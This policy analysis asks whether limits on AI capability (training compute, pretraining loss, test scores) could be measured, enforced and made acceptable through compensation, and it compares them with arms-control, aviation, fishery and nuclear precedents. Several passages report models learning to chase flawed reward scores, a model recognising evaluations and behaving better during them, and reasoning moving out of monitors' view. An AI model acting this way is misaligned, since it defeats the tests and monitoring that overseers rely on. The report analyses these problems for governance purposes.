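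Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, gives a military explanation instead. He argues that powerful states accepted both conventions because they had weapons they considered more effective, which made checking compliance less essential. He says governments gave only the chemical treaty a monitoring system because they thought chemical weapons were more useful on the battlefield than germ weapons. This helps explain why states agreed to ban germ weapons without inspectors in 1972. It explains less well what happened in 2001, when one government stopped a six-year effort by most members to add a monitoring system.

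That government also had its own secrets. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had been running classified defensive projects, one of which built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials who wanted to protect such work had reason to oppose visits regardless of what the drug companies thought. Industry objections made the rejection easier to defend, but the government might have made the same decision without them. Trager thinks the convention has mattered despite its lack of checks and the large Soviet violation, because states now rarely admit to having biological weapons and scientists can't openly work on them.

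### Fifty years below the speed of sound

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a boom. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent military jets over Oklahoma City several times a day for six months to see how residents would react. About a quarter said they could not learn to live with the noise. In 1973 the agency banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over American land without special permission.

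The rule removed what could have been the largest market for supersonic airliners. Concorde entered service in 1976 and flew mainly over the Atlantic. Braniff, an American airline, briefly flew it between Washington and Dallas at ordinary speeds. Concorde might well have failed without the rule, because it burned a lot of fuel and oil prices had jumped. Pan Am and TWA had dropped their options to buy it a few weeks before the FAA issued the rule, and Congress had stopped funding Boeing's competing design in 1971.

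With so little left to sell, no supersonic industry developed to demand the rule's repeal. The rest of aviation grew enormously, as airlines made money from larger and more efficient aircraft that cruise at about the same speed today as in the 1960s. The rule was also easy to enforce, since everyone below would have heard the sonic boom from a violation.

The rule limited speed as a proxy for noise, so manufacturers had less reason to develop a quiet supersonic aircraft, which they still couldn't have flown at full speed over land. NASA and a few companies eventually worked on quieter supersonic flight anyway. In January 2025 a test aircraft from the start-up Boom Supersonic broke the sound barrier over California without a boom audible on the ground. That June President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the speed limit and replace it with a noise standard. The rule had lasted 52 years and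 lost its political support when sonic booms began to look avoidable.

### Why some limits drift

A workable limit has to lie above what ordinary customers need and below what the dangerous activity needs. For uranium, those two levels have stayed far apart. Most power reactors still use fuel enriched to 5% or less, and physics determines how highly enriched the uranium for a practical bomb must be. With computers, ordinary customers needed more speed every year, while the speed needed to design a weapon was low to begin with and depended on the designer's skill. By the mid-1990s, there may have been no limit that would have stopped a weapons laboratory without also blocking ordinary customers. Officials responded by raising the limit as those customers' needs grew.

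A limit is under most pressure when companies will cross it simply by improving what they already sell, so the sales it blocks today can be a misleading measure of that pressure. Few customers in the restricted countries wanted a computer above the American limit. In 2001 companies applied for only 16 licences for machines rated at 85,000 MTOPS or more, and the government approved all but one. In the 2004 financial year all the applications for computer equipment, software and technology for China were worth $35 million, compared with $780 million in actual computer exports to that country. The industry still lobbied hard, because it expected China to become its most important market and knew that its ordinary products would soon reach the limit. By contrast, chemical companies never expected to sell sarin, and Boeing had stopped planning for a faster airliner.

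A limit is also harder to hold when people can combine permitted items into a forbidden one. Computers below the limit could work together as a larger machine, so a rule that counted each computer separately missed part of what officials wanted to control. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this by counting a plant's yearly total. Uranium is easier because combining batches of 5% fuel doesn't raise the enrichment level, although a state that has centrifuges can enrich the fuel further.

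How easily a government can change a limit only partly explains whether the limit lasts. Presidents raised the computer limit seven times between 1993 and early 2002, each time with little more than a report to Congress. GAO repeatedly found those reports inadequate but didn't manage to stop the increases. The supersonic rule was also easy to change, since it was an ordinary regulation that one agency could have rewritten at any time, yet it lasted for half a century because hardly anyone with money wanted it gone. Making a limit hard to change can slow a powerful industry down, though perhaps only until the industry persuades the government to leave the agreement or ignore it.

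An AI capability threshold would start with several of the computer limit's weaknesses. Ordinary products are moving toward the threshold, and because nobody knows at what level AI becomes dangerous, officials would struggle to defend a number when a company says its next model is harmless. A limit on training computation, like the one in MIRI's draft, would also be a proxy, as MTOPS was. The supersonic ban is a more encouraging precedent for a threshold far above current products, but airlines could grow profitably without approaching the limit.

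AI companies may also react to inspectors more like the drug companies did than like the chemical companies did. Someone could copy a model's trained parameters onto a few storage drives, and its training methods may be worth billions to a competitor. The chemical industry had a milder fear of losing trade secrets to inspectors. It overcame that fear by testing inspections in working plants for several years before governments finished the treaty, and by getting access to export markets in return for accepting inspections.

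## Can a limit on AI capability be measured and kept in place?

An inspector can measure uranium enrichment because it is a physical property, but AI capability isn't one, so a law has to limit something that tends to rise with capability. The main candidates are the computation used in training, how well the model predicts text, and its test scores. An inspector can check computation before or during training, prediction after the first stage of training, and most test scores only once the model is nearly finished. Later checks reveal more about what the model can do but leave less time to stop the work.

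### Training computation

A language model uses adjustable numbers, called parameters, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a passage of text. For each token of training data, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter. The total for training, in floating-point operations (FLOP), is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, six times the ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement.

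The developer knows how many operations a training run will use before it starts, and an inspector can check that number against the hardware, because chips have a maximum speed. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI would leave unmonitored, would need about five years at typical efficiency to perform 10^24 operations.

A fixed limit on computation allows more capability every year, because developers get more from each operation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given capability to about a sixth each year. After three years at that rate, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would allow what takes 216 times as much computation today (6 × 6 × 6), or about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Even the 10^22 FLOP that MIRI's draft lets anyone use without approval would by then achieve what takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP today, twice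 the draft's ceiling.

American officials raised their limit on exported computers, but a limit on AI computation would allow more capable systems over time even if officials left it unchanged. To hold capability steady for three years, they would have to cut the limit from 10^24 to about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, half of what the draft now leaves unregulated. The limit would then apply to many more universities and small companies.

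A defender of the cap can reply that the sixfold rate comes from a period without one. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which take a lot of computation. Some improvements also depend on scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new model design saves only about 10% in a run of 10^20 FLOP but makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. Under a low cap, developers could not use the fourfold gain and might never discover it.

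The table shows how many times more computation a developer would need today to match a run at the fixed limit in a later year. Half speed means six years of progress under the cap equal three without it.

| Speed of algorithmic progress under the cap | After 3 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 216 times | 46,656 times |
| Half | 15 times | 216 times |
| A quarter | 4 times | 15 times |

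Nobody has tried such a cap, so there is no good way to choose a row in the table. Even if progress slowed to a quarter of its present speed, a moratorium lasting decades would need regular revisions.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has provided evidence for both sides. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in a single run, as long as its research keeps getting more productive. But he calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, for generating training data and for later stages of training. A cap on each run would still let a company run thousands of smaller experiments.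 To get the slowdown that defenders of a cap hope for, a government would also have to limit total research computation, or restrict the research itself as MIRI proposes.

His colleague Sam McCandlish said that the 10^26 FLOP threshold California and New York use to define frontier models can, on its own, miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said the threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. He expects algorithms to improve faster as AI takes over more of the research.

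The disclosure worried some people who favour international monitoring of chips. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) feared that dangerous training would soon fit on clusters too small to monitor. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic had said "most", so its largest models may have used more. A training run of 10^26 FLOP is still out of reach of a small cluster, since sixteen H100s would take about 500 years. Three more years of sixfold annual gains would cut the time for equivalent training to a little over two years.

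### Pretraining loss

The first stage of training, pretraining, teaches a model to predict text. Engineers test the model on text it has not seen and check how much probability it assigned to each token that came next. The penalty for one token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.11 if the model gave the right token a 90% chance, 0.69 at 50%, and 4.6 at 1%. The average penalty is the model's loss, and a lower loss is better.

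Perplexity expresses a model's loss as a number of choices. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so people also call it log-perplexity.

Predicting text can draw on other skills. For example, a system can predict the last line of a calculation much more easily if it can do the calculation. Researchers have found that models of different sizes with the same loss, a measure of prediction error, do about equally well on many tasks, at least before further training. They have also found that some abilities appear only when loss falls below a certain level.

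In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way to slow AI development. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures, although he acknowledged that this would help competitors. GPT-4 had a log-perplexity, or loss, of about 0.91, and current models are below 0.8. He expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7.

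GPT-4 had a perplexity of about 2.5, equivalent to a choice among 2.5 equally likely tokens, and Pachocki's next range begins at about two. The difference looks small partly because much of any text is easy to predict. A model can improve only on the harder tokens, and the valuable abilities may lie in predicting those.

OpenAI may not be far from that range. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's paper, reports that an unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. From there, OpenAI would reach Pachocki's range in two and a half to four months at the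 recent rate, or in roughly one and a half to two and a half years at the older rate.

The evidence for the acceleration comes from 13 models and a small set of test text taken from OpenAI's own codebase. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured loss produced the shape of the curve. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this but considers it possible. He also points out that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can change the average loss per token even if the model is no better.

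Pachocki named four problems with his own proposal:

- Developers' figures are hard to compare.
- Loss does not translate directly into particular abilities that a safety test could check.
- Loss leaves out progress made after pretraining.
- Nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss that any model could reach.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the first of these problems is fairly easy to fix. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest that an outside body could test every company's models on the same text, which would at least give everyone the same measurement. But Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, found that a model's training data largely determines how its loss on one kind of text relates to its loss on another and to its performance on tasks. Models trained on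 different data could therefore have the same loss on the shared text but differ in ability.

### Gains that loss leaves out

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as coding problems, and the computer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Pretraining loss is fixed by then, so it can't reflect the gains from this stage. Kaplan considers this the main weakness of using pretraining loss as a limit. 机器之心 gives the figures he used. The right-hand column is Anthropic's index of general capability, which combines many tests.

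| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different text and in different units, so losses can be compared only within a company. OpenAI's score rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss. A loss limit of 0.89 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

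Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A model with very low loss is probably very capable, but a model with higher loss may be very capable too. A cap requires an upper bound, to guarantee that no permitted model is too capable.

A loss limit could still slow progress considerably. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among those with the same pretraining perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as the leading scores for such models (plausible range 35% to 75%). If closed models behave similarly, a loss limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result would carry over, and the slowdown may be smaller because companies that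 could no longer improve pretraining would put more money and researchers into everything else. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for reinforcement learning to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then help build smarter ones without breaking the limit.

### How developers might respond to a loss limit

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any token containing Z, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single Z in the test text would make its loss infinite. An auditor would notice that, but Kaplan's examples are subtler, such as changing how quickly the adjustments to the model's weights shrink near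 the end of pretraining, or training the model partly on an objective other than predicting the next token.

Companies sometimes have honest reasons to make such changes, so an auditor may be unable to tell a trick from an ordinary design decision. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a company loses no sales by making its loss worse if the finished product is unharmed. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little more to bring out hidden ability. They expect auditors to catch the worst abuses and think the rules could improve over time.

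Kaplan also argues that a cap on pretraining could make AI more dangerous, because companies would train smaller pretrained models more heavily with reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and a scoring mistake in one of them can teach a model to pursue the score instead of what its developers wanted. He links some recent safety incidents to such faulty tasks.

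His evidence includes four models that went through later training in the same period. On Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, larger and stronger pretrained models got lower (better) scores, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This support is thin because there are only four models, all from one company, and Kaplan concedes that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

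Letting pretraining continue also carries a risk. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people and monitoring software a chance to catch bad intentions. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing anything down. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring software to improve along with the models, and he considers uncontrolled reinforcement learning the greater danger. Neither company has published evidence that settles the question. A government could avoid part of the problem Kaplan describes by limiting both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

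### Capability tests

A more direct approach is to test what finished models can do. One test is rarely enough, because models eventually get nearly everything right. Researchers therefore combine many tests into a capability index, such as the one from the research group Epoch AI. The reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index uses item response theory, a statistical method for putting test-takers and tests on one scale. In a simple version, a model's expected score on a test is

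1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. The computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results. A model doesn't have to take every test, so researchers can compare models years apart, as long as enough tests link them.

The formula also shows why old tests stop being useful. If a equals 1, a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty has an expected score of 50%, and a model two capability points higher gets 88%. A model three points above the difficulty gets 95%, and another two points raise its score only to 99%. The same improvement adds 38 correct answers out of a hundred in the first case and four in the second, a gain small enough to come mostly from luck or errors in the answer key.

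An index can also have several versions. According to *Epoch AI*, a page in the same collection, Anthropic's version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them private, and its scores are not directly comparable with those of Epoch AI's public version. Anthropic also tested its own models with its best internal settings but OpenAI's with publicly available settings. A regulator would have to standardize the tests and settings, and keep the questions secret so that developers could not train on them.

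METR uses a more intuitive scale, the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes about half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. It also concluded that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

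Capability is hard to measure in large part because the tests need long tasks. To find out that a task takes a person three days, METR has to pay skilled people to spend three days on it, and some of them fail. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could complete nearly all the test tasks, and many of the human times for the longest ones were estimates. At the doubling rate METR reported in November, going from 5.3 to 66 hours would take about 13 months.

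*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain. If the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical skilled workers, all the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This would matter little for forecasting how fast AI is improving, but a legal limit of 24 hours might really be a limit of 10 hours or of 55.

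Another problem is that tests relying on human judgement become unreliable at the level a ban is meant to forbid, because a superintelligence would by definition greatly exceed the people judging its work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Both findings are evidence that AI still lags at work where nobody can check the answer automatically, but they depend on having people who can recognise good work.

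Test results can overstate AI's usefulness too. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from capability scores with the length of task that models handle in real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The tests may still be accurate about what they measure, since real projects are messier than test tasks. But a company told to stop because of a test score could fairly object that its model can't yet do the corresponding job.

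### Access to the models

Kaplan thinks capability scores are harder to fake than loss, because a company that wants a low score must either weaken its product or lie. This is a good argument about models on sale, but a company that keeps a model for its own researchers has no customers to disappoint, and the strongest models are often internal. According to 机器之心, an unreleased Anthropic model scored 186.3 on the company's index in November, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best model on the market. A limit that inspectors check only at release would miss a more capable model already in use inside the company.

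Kaplan would therefore place independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of employees. METR has already done something close to this for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance. Even with access, METR was quite uncertain how to interpret the evidence.

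Because of the redactions, outsiders have to take METR's judgement largely on trust. The redactions do not show that Anthropic was hiding a violation, and a company can reasonably keep details of how to build better AI from its competitors. A company may accept relying on trust when it invited the evaluator in, but a foreign government deciding whether a rival has broken a treaty would probably want more evidence.

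### Where to set the limit

Nobody knows which computation total, loss or test score corresponds to superintelligence, so officials would have to leave a margin for error, and a wide margin would restrict ordinary products. MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is below the computation used to train models that companies have already released for public download. A ban on models with a loss below 0.75 on OpenAI's scale would leave GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.761, on the market, but it would have stopped the unreleased November model, mainly for being better than Astra.

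With a narrow margin, on the other hand, developers might build a dangerous system without crossing the limit, and the first sign of danger could be something the system did. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would allow most of the Claude models released in 2026, and a loss limit of 0.70 would allow another large improvement in pretraining, with any amount of reinforcement learning on top. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, warned in early 2025 that rules based on capability need accurate tests and that the tests were not on track to fill that role.

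Using several measures together helps, but how a law combines them matters. A law that stops work when any one limit is crossed is less likely to miss a dangerous model, but it will also stop more harmless ones. If work must stop only when all the limits are crossed, a developer can stay legal by keeping one number down, and loss would be the easiest to manipulate. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a general capability score, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Larsen and colleagues also want several measures but would accept a loss limit alone as a start.

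Whichever measure the limit used, research would continue unless the law restricted it too. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies would accumulate better algorithms they were not allowed to use. If the limit ended or a company broke it, capability could jump to nearly the level it would have reached without the limit. Thieves could also pass the algorithms to someone outside the agreement. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit, because the benefit of months or years of delay may outweigh the harm from faster progress afterwards.

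Officials could reduce that risk by lowering the computation limit as algorithms improve. Each reduction would forbid training that had been legal the year before, and officials would be asking companies to accept it based on an estimate of algorithmic progress that depends largely on the companies' own unpublished data.

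## How much money and work depends on more capable AI, and could the losers be compensated?

In autumn 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had revenue of about $50 billion a year, and investors valued the company at $1.25 trillion, about 25 times its annual revenue. They were paying mostly for expected growth, so the damage from a freeze on AI capability depends on how much of that growth needs better models.

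### What the industry earns and has promised to spend

OpenAI's revenue had risen 77% in a year, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). Anthropic, its main competitor, grew much faster. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier, according to the prospectus it had to file before selling shares to the public, as reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports another $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone.

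OpenAI still loses money, and whether Anthropic does depends on which costs are counted. Anthropic recorded a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for the increased value of notes that convert into its shares. Its operating loss was $693 million. Excluding pay in shares and some donations, it made a profit of $1.6 billion, a margin of about 10%. On the same basis, its margin was 19% in the second quarter and 11% in the third.

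| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue at the latest rate | $50 billion | $67 billion (third quarter × 4) |
| Valuation in November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | $1.5 trillion at its share sale |
| Commitments for chips and data centres | More than $665 billion | About $800 billion |

Anthropic's revenue figure includes the share that partners keep and OpenAI's excludes it, so the two are not quite comparable. The commitments equal 12 or 13 years of each company's present revenue. Both companies signed these contracts expecting to sell far more AI than they do now. If a freeze stopped that growth, they might be unable to pay, and part of the loss would fall on chip-makers, cloud companies and lenders.

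Some of those suppliers are also shareholders. In February 2026 Amazon invested $50 billion in OpenAI, and Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank invested $30 billion each, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). Amazon rents out computing power and Nvidia sells AI chips, so a freeze would hurt both their sales and the value of their stakes. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Estimates of the total loss have to avoid double counting, since Amazon's share price already includes its stakes in AI developers.

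Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, together spent about $400 billion on capital investments in 2025, much of it for AI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentions Google's plan to raise another $80 billion for its AI expansion.

Ordinary savers bear a growing share of the risk. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, breaking the $75 billion record set in June by SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors (Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026)). Many more people own AI companies through their pensions. At the end of 2025, seven technology companies, most of them investing heavily in AI, made up about a third of the S&P 500, the index of large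 American companies that many pension funds track.

The industry employs few people for its size. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September and nearly $13 million of annual revenue per employee. Nvidia had about 36,000 employees at the start of 2025. Many more people make chips, build data centres and install power lines, and the construction workers among them depend on continued growth. Far more people than that use AI in their jobs. OpenAI counted more than 9 million paying business users in February, but a freeze would let them keep the tools they have.

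### How much of the price rests on better models

A rough way to value an existing business is to multiply its yearly profit by the number of years' profit investors would pay for it. Suppose OpenAI's revenue stayed at $50 billion and it kept 30% as profit. Investors might pay 15 times yearly profit for a sound company that had stopped growing.

- $50 billion × 30% = $15 billion of profit a year
- $15 billion × 15 = $225 billion

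The reported valuation is $1,025 billion higher, so on these assumptions 82% of it depends on growth. The same calculation for Anthropic gives about $300 billion, a fifth of the valuation at which investors bought in November.

A margin of 30% is well above Anthropic's 11%, and OpenAI is losing money. But both companies spend heavily on developing the next model, and a strict freeze would end much of that spending. Price competition could lower the margin, though, and at 10% OpenAI's existing business would be worth only $75 billion.

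If the $225 billion is about right, the $1,025 billion gap is an upper bound on the value a freeze would destroy, because existing models could still spread to more businesses and become cheaper to run. At the same margin and multiple, OpenAI would need revenue of about $278 billion, 5.6 times its current revenue, to justify its whole valuation. It would reach that in three years if revenue kept growing by 77% a year, though investors would also want a return for waiting.

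Nobody knows how much of that growth existing models could deliver. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said growth slowed in the first half of 2026 and picked up after the company launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Mowshowitz partly blames Anthropic's slower third quarter on the quality of its models relative to its competitors'. Both episodes suggest revenue depends on new models, but partly because customers move to whichever company has the best one. If a freeze applied to everyone, no company would lose customers to a more capable model.

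The valuations are shaky as well. The investors who set OpenAI's price in November had put in $11 billion, less than 1% of their valuation of the company. Anthropic sold its IPO shares at $83, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Trading opened the next day at $111.50, and *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin 2026) puts the company's opening value above $2 trillion. The increase of roughly $500 billion was more than twice the estimated value of OpenAI's existing business.

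The losses depend greatly on whether a ban withdraws current models, freezes capability or sets a distant limit. The table uses the same 30% margin and multiple of 15 for OpenAI and does not discount for the time revenue would take to grow.

| Measure | Assumption | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | No sales at all | Up to $1,250 billion |
| Freeze | Revenue stays at $50 billion | $1,025 billion |
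| Freeze | Revenue doubles | $800 billion |
| Freeze | Revenue triples | $575 billion |
| Distant limit | A tenth of the price depends on passing it | $125 billion |

Withdrawal would also hurt customers who have reorganised their work around AI, and they may value the products at well above what they pay.

The figure of one tenth in the last row is only an illustration, because a share price doesn't show what investors expect from superintelligence in particular. It may be too low. In Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic makes AI that improves AI the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its competitors without such AI. A distant limit might forbid developing it, but if the limit also stopped competitors, it would remove much of the danger of losing to them.

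### Paying the cod workers

Governments have sometimes paid people whose work they stopped. One of the largest such programmes followed the closure of the cod fishery off Newfoundland, where boats had fished for five centuries. On 2 July 1992 Canada's fisheries minister, John Crosbie, banned commercial fishing of northern cod for two years because the breeding stock had fallen by three-quarters since 1990. He expected 19,000 fishermen and fish-plant workers to need help and offered them C$225 a week. *The Newfoundland Fishery and Economy Twenty Years after the Northern Cod Moratorium* (Schrank and Roy, 2013) describes how angry fishermen tried to force their way into his press conference.

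The offer soon improved. The median worker who later joined the aid programme had earned C$14,668 a year before the closure and had an income of C$16,609 in 1992, according to Government of Canada figures. The number of people who needed help grew to about 40,000 as the government closed other fisheries. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Cod Moratorium of 1992* calls the job losses the largest layoff in Canadian history.

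In 1994 the government began a second programme, the Atlantic Groundfish Strategy, to support its clients while they found other work. Its budget was C$1.9 billion, or roughly C$47,000 for each of the 40,025 clients. Human Resources Development Canada's *Evaluation of The Atlantic Groundfish Strategy (TAGS)* (1998) counted clients as having moved on if they earned at least 80% of their old income from something other than cod and similar fish, without relying more on unemployment insurance. By 1996 only 27% had done so, mostly by catching or processing other seafood. About 3% of all clients had moved on through work outside fishing. The programme ran over budget, and the government ended it in 1998, a year early.

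Most clients had poor prospects elsewhere. Nearly three-quarters had not finished school, half were 40 or older, and many lived in remote villages with few other jobs. The evaluation also found that people in the programme were less likely to have a job than similar people outside it. The payments may have discouraged some from looking for work, and the government kept describing the ban as temporary, which gave them a reason to wait for it to end.

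Canada tried to shrink the industry too. It bought back 876 fishing licences for C$24.8 million, about C$28,000 each, but the Auditor General's *Rationalization and Renewal* notes that too much capacity remained. According to evidence given to Canada's House of Commons in 1997, the fleet could catch at least twice the available fish even before the crisis, and boats and equipment kept improving. A government that bought surplus AI chips would have a similar problem, because engineers would get more from the chips that remained.

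The moratorium was planned for two years but lasted 32. Crab and shrimp made Newfoundland's fishery as a whole more valuable than before, though they need fewer workers. The government reopened the commercial cod fishery in 2024 with a quota of 18,000 tonnes (SeafoodSource's *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent*). It raised the quota to 59,000 tonnes in 2026, when scientists judged the stock healthy for the first time since the closure (Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026)).

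Compensating for lost capital would cost more than supporting workers in AI, the reverse of Canada's situation. Suppose 100,000 people, from AI researchers to data-centre electricians, lost their jobs because of a freeze, and a government gave each of them $100,000. This would cost $10 billion, about 1% of the gap in OpenAI's valuation. Most of them would also find new work more easily than a 50-year-old fisherman in a village with one fish plant.

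### Paying the owners of nuclear plants

Germany's nuclear phase-out gives a better idea of what owners can expect. A 2002 law set how much more electricity each reactor could produce before closing. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in late 2010. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government reversed that decision, shut eight reactors and ordered the rest to close by 2022.

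The companies sued, and in 2016 Germany's constitutional court upheld the phase-out and ruled that it was not an expropriation. But the court required compensation for electricity that some companies had been promised in 2002 and could no longer produce, and for investments companies had made relying on the 2010 extension. They were not entitled to the profits they had hoped to make from the extra years. In 2020 the court sent back the government's first attempt at a compensation law.

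In March 2021 the government agreed to pay €2.4 billion in all. Nuclear Engineering International gives the division:

| Company | Payment |
|---|---|
| Vattenfall | €1,425 million |
| RWE | €880 million |
| EnBW | €80 million |
| E.ON/PreussenElektra | €42.5 million |

Greentech Media's *Germany settles nuclear phase-out legal disputes for $2.9B* reports that the two largest payments were mainly for lost electricity sales, while the two smaller ones were for investments made after the extension. In return, the companies dropped all their lawsuits. Sweden's state-owned Vattenfall had also brought an arbitration claim for about €4.7 billion and settled for less than a third of that. Its chief executive, Anna Borg, called the deal conservative but acceptable, according to S&P Global. The phase-out went ahead as planned, apart from a delay of a few months during the 2022 energy crisis.

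So compensation can remove an industry's legal objections at a modest price, though in this case it took ten years. The companies received the most for losing a right already written into law, to generate a stated quantity of electricity. No government has promised AI developers the right to train more capable models, but a licensing scheme could create one by accident. If a government licensed a company to train models up to some level for ten years, and the company built data centres relying on that licence, cancelling it early would closely resemble Merkel's reversal. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by stating in each licence that the limit may be lowered.

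### The drilling halt in the Gulf of Mexico

The American halt to deepwater drilling in 2010 was closer in form to an AI freeze, because it stopped new wells and let existing ones keep producing. On 20 April an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and started an enormous oil spill from a BP well. At the end of May the Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to drilling new wells in more than 500 feet of water, which stopped work on 33 rigs.

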